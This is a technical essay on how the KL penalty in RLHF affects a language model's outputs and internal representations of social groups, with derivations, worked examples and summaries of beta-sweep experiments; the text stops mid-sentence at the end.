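# Does KL-regularised reinforcement learning from human feedback change a language model's style or its representations of social groups?

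## The claim and the training it concerns

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. It became widely known through ChatGPT, and developers use it to make chatbots more helpful and less offensive. Language models learn a great deal about social groups, including stereotypes, from the text they are trained on, and researchers disagree about what later training does to this knowledge. One view, in its strong form, is that RLHF, like any other training on comparisons between answers, changes how a model talks about Muslims or Black Americans but not what it has learned about them.

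Resnik (2024), in *Large Language Models Are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models*, comes close to that position. In ordinary text, the word *nurse* appears near *hospital* because of what the word means, and near *she* because most nurses are women. A model that learns only to predict text has no basis for treating the first pattern as knowledge and the second as prejudice. RLHF then has to change some of what the model learned without damaging the rest, while a term in the training objective penalises moving far from the starting model. Resnik concludes that such training can have only a limited effect, and quotes a study of dialect prejudice by Valentin Hofmann and colleagues, who wrote that racial stereotypes "remain unaffected on a deeper level" after human feedback training.

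One of Resnik's own examples gives some reason to doubt the strong claim. Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write malicious code, and the models then gave harmful advice on matters unrelated to software, including a suggestion to have a husband killed. This was fine-tuning on examples, without RLHF, but it shows that later training can affect a model's behaviour well beyond the topic it covers.

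The broader superficial alignment hypothesis holds that a model gets nearly all its knowledge in pretraining and that later training only teaches it which format to answer in. Lambert (2025) rejects this hypothesis in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, pointing out that reinforcement learning on some mathematics problems can raise a base model's scores across a range of reasoning tests. Those cases involve mathematics and a different kind of reward, so they count against the general hypothesis more than against the claim about social groups. Lambert describes preference training itself as largely about style.

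The strong claim combines three separate questions: whether the model's outputs change, whether its internal representations change, and whether the KL term, which keeps the model near its starting point, is the cause. An experiment can answer one of these without answering the others.

### From raw text to a reward model

In pretraining, the first stage, a developer trains the model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text, mostly from the web. The resulting base model does little except continue text. When Lambert gives Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it completes the sentence with George W. Bush and then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and the calendar. Everything the developer does after pretraining is called post-training.

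Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually comes first. The model still predicts tokens, but now on example answers in a question-and-answer format. Human comparisons come next. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) set the pattern at OpenAI with InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3. Forty hired contractors wrote demonstration answers for the SFT data, which covered about 13,000 prompts, and ranked the model's outputs on about 33,000 prompts. The reinforcement learning stage used 31,000 prompts with no human labels. Ouyang and colleagues say that the procedure fits the model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly these contractors and the researchers, and not to human values at large. A stereotype that no contractor saw therefore received no direct correction.

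The rankings go into training a reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score. The standard formula comes from Bradley and Terry, who published it in 1952 as a model of paired comparisons:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma(r_1 - r_2), \qquad \text{where } r_1 = r(x,y_1) \text{ and } r_2 = r(x,y_2)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are two answers, $r(x,y)$ is the score of an answer, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns a difference in scores into a probability. The left-hand side is the probability that a judge prefers the first answer. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to minimise $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r))$, where $y_c$ is the answer people chose and $y_r$ the one they rejected. Only differences between scores matter. Each score applies to a whole answer, and the contractor never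 marks which phrase was offensive. The reward model is normally a language model itself, with a small extra layer that outputs the score, so it retains what it learned in pretraining. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, note that this includes whatever social biases the underlying model has.

### The objective and its penalty

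The last stage adjusts the language model so that its answers score well. Reward alone is a poor target. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that the ideal solution would be a model that puts all its probability on the best-scoring text, and that this holds even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly. Real reward models are also imperfect, and a language model can drift into gibberish that happens to score highly. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from a frozen copy of an earlier model:

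$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\Big[\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big) \Big]$$

The symbols are as follows.

- $\theta$ stands for the weights of the model in training, and $\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)$ for the probabilities it gives to all possible answers to the prompt $x$.
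- $D$ is the collection of training prompts, and $\mathbb{E}$ means an average, first over prompts and then over answers $y$ that the model itself generates.
- $r(x,y)$ is the reward model's score.
- $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the frozen copy, the reference policy.
- $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Written out, it is the average of $\log\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ over the model's own answers.
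- $\beta$ (beta) sets the price of moving away. A larger beta keeps the model closer to the reference policy.

Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, and the reference policy gives the stereotyped one 30% of the time and the neutral one 70%. Training changes these probabilities to 3% and 97%. The KL divergence is then about 0.25, so with beta at 0.1 the penalty is 0.025 points of reward. The gain in expected reward outweighs this penalty once the neutral answer scores about 0.1 points higher than the stereotyped one.

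Resnik describes the penalty as holding the parameters near their old values, but the formula compares the probabilities of outputs and includes neither weights nor activations. The reference policy, to which the penalty anchors the model, is usually the SFT model, so it already includes any changes SFT made to the model's treatment of social groups.

Developers use several methods to optimise this objective or something close to it. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Ouyang and colleagues used, samples answers, uses an additional network to estimate how much each token contributed to the score, and limits how far a single round of updates can shift the probabilities. REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) works without that network. It samples several answers to the same prompt and compares each answer's score with the average score of the others. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses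 the exact solution of the objective to learn directly from pairs of chosen and rejected answers, without a reward model or sampling. Odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO) trains the model to imitate the chosen answer, with a small penalty on the rejected one.

PPO, RLOO and DPO all use a reference policy in their standard forms. ORPO does not, so if an ORPO-trained model keeps its old stereotypes, the KL penalty cannot be the reason. PPO also limits each round of updates, but *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) explains that this limit is separate from the KL penalty. It restricts how much the model can change from one version to the next, and many small changes can still add up to a large one.

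Much of what is cited as evidence about RLHF comes from models trained by other methods. Meta trained the Llama 3.1 chat models with SFT, rejection sampling and DPO. In rejection sampling, the developer generates several answers, keeps the ones the reward model scores highest, and fine-tunes on those. Tülu 3, an open recipe from the Allen Institute for AI, follows SFT and DPO with reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics problems. Lambert reports that KL penalties have become less common as such training has spread, and that many pipelines for reasoning models omit them. Comparing a base model with its "Instruct" version therefore measures the effect of the whole training recipe. To isolate the effect of the penalty, an experimenter has to vary beta and hold everything else fixed.

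### Four levels at which a model can change

In 2023, Lambert and colleagues listed how RLHF modifies a model's representations as an open question in the field. The question is difficult partly because "the model changed" can refer to its wording, probabilities, activations or weights, and a "style only" account makes a different prediction for each.

Wording is the text a user reads. Supporters and critics of the account both expect training to change it, so evidence that an aligned model writes more politely about immigrants than its base model doesn't favour either side.

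The probabilities of stereotyped continuations can reveal more than the model's visible answers, because a model assigns a probability to every possible next word, including the ones it never prints. Suppose a base model, after "The nurse said that", gives *she* 80% and *he* 10%, and the aligned model gives 55% and 35%. The most likely word is still *she*, so a test that records only the top answer would miss the shift. When two words are nearly tied, a tiny shift can change the top answer. The style-only account's predictions depend on the prompt. If the prompt names a group and asks for an opinion of it, contractors would probably have marked down a stereotyped reply, so its probability should fall. If the prompt only implies the group, through a dialect or a first name, contractors had much less to react to, so the base model's odds should persist. Researchers call the first kind of bias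 overt and the second covert.

Activations are the numbers that a network computes at each layer as it processes a text. A pattern of activations that encodes a concept, such as the race of a person in the text, is a representation of that concept. The claim is mostly about these representations. It predicts that the aligned model encodes a group and its associated traits just as the base model did, and that the difference arises in later steps, where the network turns the encoding into words. The group and the stereotype need separate tests. A model must register race to answer questions about the civil rights movement, so finding that the aligned model still does so is weak evidence that it still links race to intelligence or crime.

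Under any version of the account, training must change the weights, because fixed weights would give the same probabilities for the same prompt. The account implies at most that the changes are small or mostly in the layers nearest the output. Neither finding would settle much by itself, because a small change in the right place can alter how the network computes its output, and a large change can leave its behaviour almost the same.

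### Reading activations and intervening on them

A probe is a simple classifier that takes a model's activations as its input. To build one for race, a researcher might run 2,000 short texts about job applicants through the model, half with first names common among Black Americans and half with first names common among white Americans, and save the activations at one layer. The researcher then trains a linear classifier to predict the group from those activations. If its predictions are correct 95% of the time on names it wasn't trained on, that layer contains information about race that a linear classifier can easily read.

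However, the rest of the network may not use the information that the classifier finds. Another probe could probably recover from the same activations whether the name has more than five letters, but that wouldn't show that name length affects the model's hiring advice. The style-only account predicts that a race probe will work equally well on the base model and the aligned model. The same result would occur if the aligned model still encoded race but no longer connected it to anything else.

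Activation patching tests whether a model uses the information in its activations. Suppose two prompts differ only in a name, such as "Jamal asked the bank for a loan. The bank said" and the same words with "Greg", and the model gives *no* a probability of 40% after the Jamal prompt and 25% after the Greg prompt. The researcher runs the Jamal prompt, saves the activations at the name in, for example, layer 10, and then runs the Greg prompt with the saved activations replacing its own at that position. If the probability of *no* rises from 25% towards 40%, the saved activations carry something that affects the answer. If it stays at 25%, the activations at that position don't carry the difference on their own.

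A base model and its aligned version normally share an architecture, so a researcher can also copy activations from one into the other. If activations from a middle layer of the base model bring a stereotype back in the aligned model, the aligned model's later layers can still use the old encoding. Post-training must then have changed something earlier in the network, contrary to the style-only prediction. If the stereotype does not return, the change is in the later layers. Repeating the test layer by layer narrows down where the change occurred. However, copied activations can put a network into a state that no ordinary prompt would produce, so its output may not reflect how it normally works.

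## What the KL penalty preserves, and what it leaves free

Probes and activation patching can show what happened inside a particular model, but not whether the KL penalty caused it. We can answer part of that question mathematically, because an exact formula gives the probabilities that perfect training would produce for a given reward model, reference policy and value of beta.

### The exact solution

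Take a single prompt, leave it out of the notation, and suppose that the network is flexible enough to produce any set of probabilities. The objective is then a sum over all possible answers $y$:

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}$$

Because $r(y)$ equals $\beta \log e^{r(y)/\beta}$, the reward can move inside the logarithm:

$$J(\pi) = -\beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}$$

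This is nearly a KL divergence. The only obstacle is that the numbers in the denominator don't add up to 1. Dividing them by their total, $Z$, turns them into a proper probability distribution:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Putting $\pi^*$ back into the objective gives an identity that *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) sets out in one line:

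$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The first term does not depend on the trained model. The KL divergence in the second term is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so $\pi^*$ is the only optimum. Its probability for each answer is the reference policy's probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$, then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. DPO starts from the same formula, so what follows also applies to its exact optimum.

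Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayes' rule, with the reference policy as the prior, the factor $e^{r/\beta}$ as the evidence, and the optimum as the posterior. This is literally true when the reward is the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive and beta is 1. The optimum is then the distribution of texts that the reference policy would write, given that they are inoffensive. They also consider a flat rule against curse words, which gives texts that break it zero probability and multiplies the probability of every other text by the same factor. So if a fifth of the curse-free texts about immigrants contained a stereotype before, a fifth still do.

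The mathematics gives the style-only account little support beyond that, since the formula has no term for style. A reward model that gives lower scores to sentences linking Muslims to violence would shift the posterior away from that content, just as one that gives lower scores to swearing would shift it away from swearing.

The Bayesian reading also separates the possibility that developers specify the wrong target from the possibility that training fails to reach the target they specified. A stereotype that survives RLHF could result from either. Korbak and colleagues concede that their account does not explain some observations, such as the finding by Yuntao Bai and colleagues that reward rises roughly in line with the square root of the KL divergence during training.

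### Odds, reward gaps and beta

For any two answers, dividing one optimal probability by the other cancels $Z$:

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2)} + \frac{r(y_1)-r(y_2)}{\beta}$$

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) uses this equation as its main tool. The log-odds between two answers after training equal their log-odds under the reference model plus the reward gap divided by beta. If the two answers have equal rewards, the gap is zero and they keep their reference odds, whatever the value of beta.

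An answer with zero probability under the reference policy also stays at zero, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out. But language models rarely assign an exact zero, because their last step gives every token some probability. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that, with such a reference policy, every answer keeps some probability at the optimum. So with finite rewards, the optimum can make a stereotyped answer extremely rare but can't remove it. During training, if the model would produce an answer only once in a billion tries, reinforcement learning will almost certainly never sample it, so the reward model never scores it.

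Suppose the reference policy continues a sentence about a nurse with *she* 80% of the time and *he* the other 20%. The odds of *she* are 4 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.386. The table gives the optimal share of *she* for different reward gaps between the two answers.

| Lead of *he* in reward | Beta = 1 | Beta = 0.5 | Beta = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 0.1 | 78% | 77% | 60% |
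| 0.5 | 71% | 60% | 3% |
| 1 | 60% | 35% | 0.02% |

The odds flip once the reward score of the *he* sentence leads by more than 1.386 times beta. By the Bradley-Terry formula, people would have to choose the *he* sentence 80% of the time to bring the model to an even split at beta 1, but only 53% of the time at beta 0.1. A penalty as weak as 0.1 therefore does little to preserve any habit that the reward model scores lower than the alternative.

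If an aligned model still generates *she* 80% of the time, there are at least two possible explanations. The reward model may give both sentences the same score, in which case the strength of the penalty makes no difference. Or it may score *he* slightly higher, but a large beta keeps the model close to its original odds. Lowering beta would change nothing in the first case and shift the odds towards *he* in the second, so a beta sweep could distinguish them. The reward model could also favour the stereotype. If it scores *she* half a point higher, the optimum rises to 92% *she* at beta 0.5 and above 99% at beta 0.1, so the penalty would be limiting the stereotype.

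How strongly a given beta penalises the model depends on the scale of the rewards. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) note in *Reward Bias Substitution* that multiplying every reward by some number has the same effect as dividing beta by it. Two reward models can therefore rank every pair of answers identically and still lead to different optima, and a beta of 0.1 may be a much stronger penalty in one experiment than in another. Adding the same amount to the reward of every answer to a prompt has no effect on the optimum.

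The same reasoning extends from pairs of answers to whole classes. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) splits the penalty on answers to checkable problems into parts. One part depends on how often the model is right, and the others depend on how it spreads probability among the correct answers and among the incorrect ones. If the reward depends only on correctness, moving away from the reference proportions within either group increases the penalty without increasing the reward, so each group keeps those proportions at the optimum.

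Replace correctness with politeness. Suppose the reference policy's answers to a question about a minority group break down as follows:

- 30% are polite and stereotyped.
- 20% are polite and neutral.
- 45% are rude and stereotyped.
- 5% are rude and neutral.

Suppose the reward model scores polite answers 2 points higher than rude ones, nothing else affects the score, and beta is 0.5. At the optimum, 98% of answers are polite, and 60% of the polite ones are stereotyped, the same share as in the reference policy. But the overall share of stereotyped answers falls from 75% to about 61%, because rude answers were more often stereotyped in the reference policy. A benchmark that counts stereotyped answers would show a real improvement, even though the reward model gave no weight to stereotypes.

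### A perfect reward model with a lopsided reference policy

One might hope that with good enough feedback, the model's answers would come to reflect what people prefer. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, show that the penalty usually prevents this. Their standard is called preference matching: if 70% of people prefer apples to oranges, the model should choose apples 70% of the time. For two answers, the optimum can be written as

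$$p_{\mathrm{RLHF}}(y_1) = \frac{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1)\, p_{\mathrm{reward}}(y_1)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1)\, p_{\mathrm{reward}}(y_1) + p_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2)\, p_{\mathrm{reward}}(y_2)}$$

where $p_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is each answer's share under the reference policy and $p_{\mathrm{reward}}$ is the share implied by the rewards after division by beta. The result matches human preferences in general only if beta is 1 and the reference policy gives both answers the same probability. Suppose people are evenly divided between *she* and *he* for the nurse. The rewards are then equal, and the model stays at 80 to 20. If 70% of people prefer *he*, the model at beta 1 still says *she* 63% of the time.

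The mismatch remains even when the reward model captures human preferences perfectly, so better feedback data can't remove it. Xiao and colleagues show that replacing the KL divergence with another measure from the same family, the f-divergences, doesn't remove it either. In the extreme case, which they call preference collapse, the reference policy gives one of two answers practically all the probability, and the other disappears however many people prefer it.

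They found signs of it in Llama-2-7B. For pairs of sampled answers to the same prompt, the reference policy's relative probabilities were mostly close to 0 or 1, while those implied by the reward model were much more spread out. They suspect length is part of the reason. The probability of an answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so a long answer is nearly always far less probable than a short one.

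Their remedy replaces the KL term with one that favours varied answers. Applying this term to every possible string would produce mostly gibberish, so they apply it only to answers that the reference policy already gives a reasonable probability. At beta 1, their measure of mismatch fell from 2.23 to 1.57 on Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 on OPT-1.3B. The algebra doesn't depend on these experiments, which are weak evidence about opinions of social groups because they used general data on helpful and harmless answers and because length probably has a large influence on the measure.

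Preference matching may not be the right goal for stereotypes. If 30% of people prefer the stereotyped answer, a perfectly matched model would give it 30% of the time.

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, start from what a user wants. In their example, a base policy answers a political question with a left-leaning reply 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time. The user values the left-leaning reply at 1 and the neutral one at 2. With these values as rewards and beta at 1, the optimal policy still gives the left-leaning reply 77% of the time. If the reward model exaggerates the difference by scoring the replies 0 and 3, that share drops to 31% and the user's average satisfaction rises from 1.23 to 1.69. They prove that when rewards are capped, the best reward model for the user gives the maximum reward to every answer above a certain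 threshold and zero to every answer below it. Their analysis treats the problem as a Stackelberg game, in which whoever provides the reward model moves first and the language model responds.

In this example, the lean persists because of the penalty. The reward model does distinguish the two replies, but at beta 1, overturning odds of 9 to 1 takes a reward gap of about 2.2 points, and the user's true preference creates a gap of only one point. The numbers are invented, however, and the result depends heavily on beta. At beta 0.1, the same unexaggerated rewards would cut the probability of the left-leaning reply to about 0.04%. Wang and colleagues set beta at 1 because stronger steering tends to produce degenerate text in practice, and exaggerated rewards carry a similar risk.

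### Collapse onto a single answer

When the penalty is weak, tiny differences in reward can determine which answers the model gives. GX-Chen and colleagues calculate that at a beta of 0.001, which they describe as common, a reward gap of 0.1 makes one answer about $10^{43}$ times as likely as another that was equally likely before training. The optimum then puts nearly all its probability on whatever scores highest. If that is a bland, neutral sentence, stereotypes disappear from the output, along with nearly everything else the model might have written. Such a model would score very differently on a stereotype benchmark, even though the change could be confined to its last few layers.

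They also trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, to print either 1 or 2 at random. Both numbers earned the full reward, and anything else earned nothing. Because the two rewards were equal, the formula predicts that the model keeps its original odds of printing 1 or 2. In all but one of the standard runs, across several values of beta, the model ended up printing only one of the two numbers, usually 1, which the base model already favoured.

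A run that settles on 2 doesn't fit the formula, because it reverses the starting odds even though the rewards are equal. Training uses a limited number of samples, and presumably a chance imbalance early on can grow. So equal rewards don't guarantee that training preserves the starting odds. A model that started at 80% *she* could drift to 100% even if the reward model scored both pronouns equally.

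Researchers disagree about what causes the collapse. GX-Chen and colleagues argue that the optimum itself is often concentrated on one kind of answer, so correct training leads there. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the collapse to maximising average reward, and argues that the KL penalty only counteracts it, and only with careful tuning. Both conclude that a KL penalty doesn't reliably preserve the reference policy's range of answers, which matters more for stereotypes than the cause of the collapse.

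GX-Chen and colleagues propose a correction that gives each good answer a bonus equal to beta times the amount by which its log-probability under the reference policy falls below that of the most probable good answer. In the nurse example, *he* would get a bonus of 1.386 times beta, and the optimum would be an even split at any beta. With this change, many of their runs printed 1 and 2 about equally often. Resnik treats the penalty as a limit on how much RLHF can do about bias. The correction suggests that this limit is soft, because a developer who can say which answers are equally good can cancel the reference policy's preference between them without weakening the penalty.

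### What the penalty does not cover

The formula describes only the probabilities of answers to the training prompts, but the strong claim about social groups also covers the model's representations and every kind of prompt.

Training software often estimates the penalty token by token on answers the model writes to the training prompts, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes. Prompts outside the training collection don't contribute to this estimate. If the collection has no text in African American English, for instance, the model's responses to that dialect can change without increasing the estimated penalty. The model uses the same weights for every prompt, so changes can carry over from one kind of text to another, but the objective doesn't determine whether they will.

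Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct by reinforcement learning with a KL penalty (beta 0.02) and deducted reward for long answers. The answers got shorter, as intended, but the model also expressed more confidence and got more trivia questions wrong, while its multiple-choice scores held steady. Without the deduction, confidence and accuracy did not change. The KL penalty did not prevent these side effects, though beta was small and a stronger penalty might have.

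The penalty also doesn't limit changes that SFT made earlier, and some recipes move the reference policy again later. In *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025), the SFT model is the reference policy in the first round, and each later round uses the checkpoint from the round before. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows that, with the same reward throughout, $k$ rounds have the same optimum as a single round with beta divided by $k$. Suppose the reward for *he* is one point higher than for *she*, and beta is 1. One round takes *she* from 80% to 60%, and ten rounds take it to 0.02%. The equivalence is imperfect in actual training, where resetting the reference policy gave a higher true reward than lowering beta did.

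*Certifiable Safe RLHF* also adds a loss on the SFT data to stop the model from forgetting what it learned from that data. If a model trained this way keeps its old associations, the KL penalty is only one possible cause.

### From similar outputs to similar representations

Suppose the penalty works so well that the model's probabilities hardly change on any text at all. It would be natural to conclude that its representations have hardly changed either. Mathematicians have studied this inference for the last layer of the network, where a language model turns activations into probabilities:

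$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{f(x)\cdot g(y)}}{\sum_{y'} e^{f(x)\cdot g(y')}}$$

Here $x$ is the text so far, $f(x)$ is the vector of final-layer activations, and $g(y)$ is a vector for the token $y$. The dot products $f(x)\cdot g(y)$ are called logits.

If two models give exactly the same probabilities for every text, the final-layer activations of one are an invertible linear transformation of the other's, provided that the models' vectors vary enough to span their spaces and the two spaces have the same number of dimensions. *All or None* (2024) reviews this result and extends the analysis to models of different dimensions. A linear probe that reads a person's race from one model would then have a counterpart that works equally well on the other.

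Close output probabilities don't guarantee similar representations. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) prove that the KL divergence between two models can be arbitrarily small even when no linear transformation can match up their final-layer activations. Their construction starts with a model that makes one token much more likely than any other after each text. A second model uses the same token vectors but shuffles them among the tokens. Its activations are moved so that each text keeps the same most likely token, but that token's vector now sits near those of different tokens.

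Lengthening the token vectors in both models then gives each favourite token nearly all the probability, so disagreement about the other tokens adds less and less to the KL divergence. In a numerical version, the divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001 as the length rose from 3 to 18. The similarity between the two models' activations stayed at about 0.001 throughout, on a measure where 1 is a perfect linear match.

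The construction works because the KL divergence weights every difference by its probability. If a slur follows some prompt once in a million tries and training makes it a thousand times rarer, the KL divergence rises by about one millionth. If training instead makes a one-in-a-billion slur a thousand times more common, the divergence rises by about six millionths. Associations that show up mainly in improbable words can therefore strengthen or fade with almost no increase in the KL divergence.

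In a follow-up, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, looked for conditions that would rescue the inference. Closeness in logits does guarantee similar final-layer representations. Closeness in KL divergence guarantees closeness in logits only if no token's probability falls below some minimum $\tau$, and then only loosely:

$$d_{\mathrm{logit}}^2 \;\le\; \frac{4(\log \tau)^2}{\tau}\; d_{\mathrm{KL}}$$

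With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, $\tau$ can be at most 1/50,000, so the factor in front of the KL divergence is at least 23 million and the bound rules out practically nothing. The paper also tests image models trained to imitate a teacher model. Students trained by minimising KL divergence could match the teacher's predictions while losing concepts that a linear probe could read in the teacher. Students trained on the teacher's logits kept more of these concepts.

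These results don't prove that RLHF disturbs a model's representations. The proof uses specially constructed pairs, whereas RLHF starts from a copy of the reference policy and changes it in small steps. This probably keeps the activations much closer than the theorem requires. The results also cover only the final layer. Nielsen and colleagues describe extending them to earlier layers, where a model may well encode race or religion, as an open problem.

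A large KL divergence doesn't show that the representations changed, either. Changing only the token vector for *he* could reverse the odds in the nurse example and produce a large KL divergence while leaving every activation $f(x)$ unchanged. This would be a pure case of the style-only account. We therefore can't determine what happened to the representations from the size of the KL divergence.

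A developer who wants to preserve representations can penalise changes in them directly. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Adversarial Regularization for Offline Preference Optimization*, add such a penalty to DPO and similar methods. They argue that token probabilities are a crude guide to meaning. For example, "Hi there" is close to "Hit there" in its tokens but close to "Good morning to you" in its meaning. Their method trains small additional networks to distinguish the trained model's final-layer activations from those of the reference policy, and penalises the trained model when they succeed. They report higher scores on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general chat quality, and activations that keep more of their original structure. The method compares the overall distribution of activations, so the representation of a single concept could still change. If the method did preserve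 the representation of a social group, it would also preserve the associated stereotypes.

### The version the mathematics supports

At the exact optimum of the KL-regularised objective, answers to a training prompt that receive equal rewards keep the relative probabilities they had under the reference policy. This is enough to explain how a model could become much more polite and still call nurses *she*.

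The formula alone cannot establish the strong claim. That would also require evidence that reward models score stereotyped and neutral answers alike, and that SFT had not already altered the associations before the penalty was applied. Even then, only examining the activations could show that the network still represents the group as it did before. Where the reward model scores a stereotype lower, the formula predicts a change in content just as it would predict a change in tone, and the size of the change depends on the reward gap divided by beta.

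## What happens when beta is raised or lowered

At the exact optimum, lowering beta always lets the model move further from the reference policy. Most researchers who have trained models at several values of beta found an effect in the same direction, though it was often small, and two groups reported the opposite. These experiments measured refusals, story quality, trivia errors, toxicity and sentiment, so they provide only indirect evidence about stereotypes, by showing how much the penalty restrains a model in practice.

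*Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) relies on that restraint for an argument close to the strong claim. The optimal policy must do at least as well on the full objective as the reference policy, which pays no penalty. It follows that

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) \;\le\; \frac{\Delta r}{\beta}$$

where $\Delta r$ is the gain in average reward. The paper concludes that preference optimisation which stays near the reference policy changes how a model accesses its knowledge and roughly preserves what it has stored. To get there, it assumes that stored knowledge depends only on the model's output probabilities and changes little when they change little. The pairs of models that Nielsen and colleagues constructed, with nearly identical outputs and unrelated activations, give some reason to doubt this.

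The bound is also loose at common values of beta. The argument converts the KL divergence into total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two models give to any set of answers. That distance is at most $\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}/2}$. Because the distance can never exceed 1, the bound is uninformative once the KL divergence reaches 2. At beta 0.1, a reward gain of 0.2 points allows a divergence that large.

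### Refusals, stories and confident errors

Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Instincts*, found a clear trade-off between safety and other abilities. They started with chat models that already refused most harmful requests and trained them by reinforcement learning on 15,000 prompts. The reward used no human preferences. It favoured low entropy, which means spreading little probability over alternative words, because these models' refusals have lower entropy than their compliant answers. The researchers then attacked the models with 20 kinds of jailbreak, which are prompts designed to get around refusals.

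At beta 0.0001, the model withstood 99.7% of attacks but lost 5.6 points on BBH, a set of hard reasoning tasks, and 3.7 points on the coding test HumanEval. Its reasoning and coding scores were highest at beta 0.005, where it withstood 98.3% of attacks. At 0.01, the strongest penalty, it withstood 93.6%. The model appears to be Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which withstood 84.3% before training. If so, its improvement at 0.01 was still about 60% of its improvement at 0.0001.

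The reference policy here was already an aligned model, and training mostly strengthened its existing tendency to refuse attacks. Its score on ToxiGen, a dataset for detecting implicit hate speech, rose only from 53.1 to 53.7 in the main experiment, so a model can evidently get much better at refusing attacks while improving little at recognising prejudice.

In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), Raychev, Lile and Rafailov trained models to write stories with online DPO, in which the model keeps generating new pairs of answers and a judge picks the better one. A smaller language model was the judge during training, and a larger "gold" judge, fine-tuned on Reddit users' votes on stories, rated the results. The researchers tried five values of beta from 0.1 down to 0.002. The peak gold rating rose from 357 Elo points at the largest beta to 1,122 at the smallest, although 0.02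 did slightly better than 0.01.

The smaller judge's ratings rose as well, so over this range the model was not simply exploiting one judge's faults. But the smaller judge had learned from the gold judge's labels, so the two may make the same mistakes. Very repetitive writing could also get high ratings. In one of the main runs, at beta 0.02, 94% of the stories from the best checkpoint had the same opening line. Counting stereotypes in such stories would mostly measure the content of that one template.

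Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied changes in a model's confidence in *The Alignment Paradox*. They trained Mistral-7B-Instruct with DPO on 3,000 general preference pairs and asked it 22,267 trivia questions. A confident error is a wrong answer whose tokens the model gave an average probability of at least 95%. Calibration error is the gap between the model's confidence and how often it is right.

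| Model | Confident errors | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 1,615 | 47.8% | 0.357 |
| Beta = 0.20 | 1,595 | 47.4% | 0.370 |
| Beta = 0.10 | 1,630 | 47.2% | 0.377 |
| Beta = 0.05 | 1,701 | 46.8% | 0.389 |

Every measure got slightly worse as beta fell. Cutting beta to a quarter added 106 confident errors, about half a percent of the questions. Training for longer had a far larger effect. In a separate run, the number of confident errors rose from 1,630 after one pass through the data to 2,409 after eight. Attributing a difference between two aligned models to beta therefore requires knowing how long each was trained.

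### Reward, distance and over-optimisation

In 2022, Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic reported a square-root relation between reward and KL divergence. We should expect this relation at least near the start of training, because a small change to the model raises the reward in proportion to the size of the change, while the KL divergence, which starts at its minimum of zero, grows with the square of that size.

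The exact optimum gives the same relation in one convenient case. Suppose the rewards of the reference policy's answers follow a bell curve with standard deviation $s$. Then

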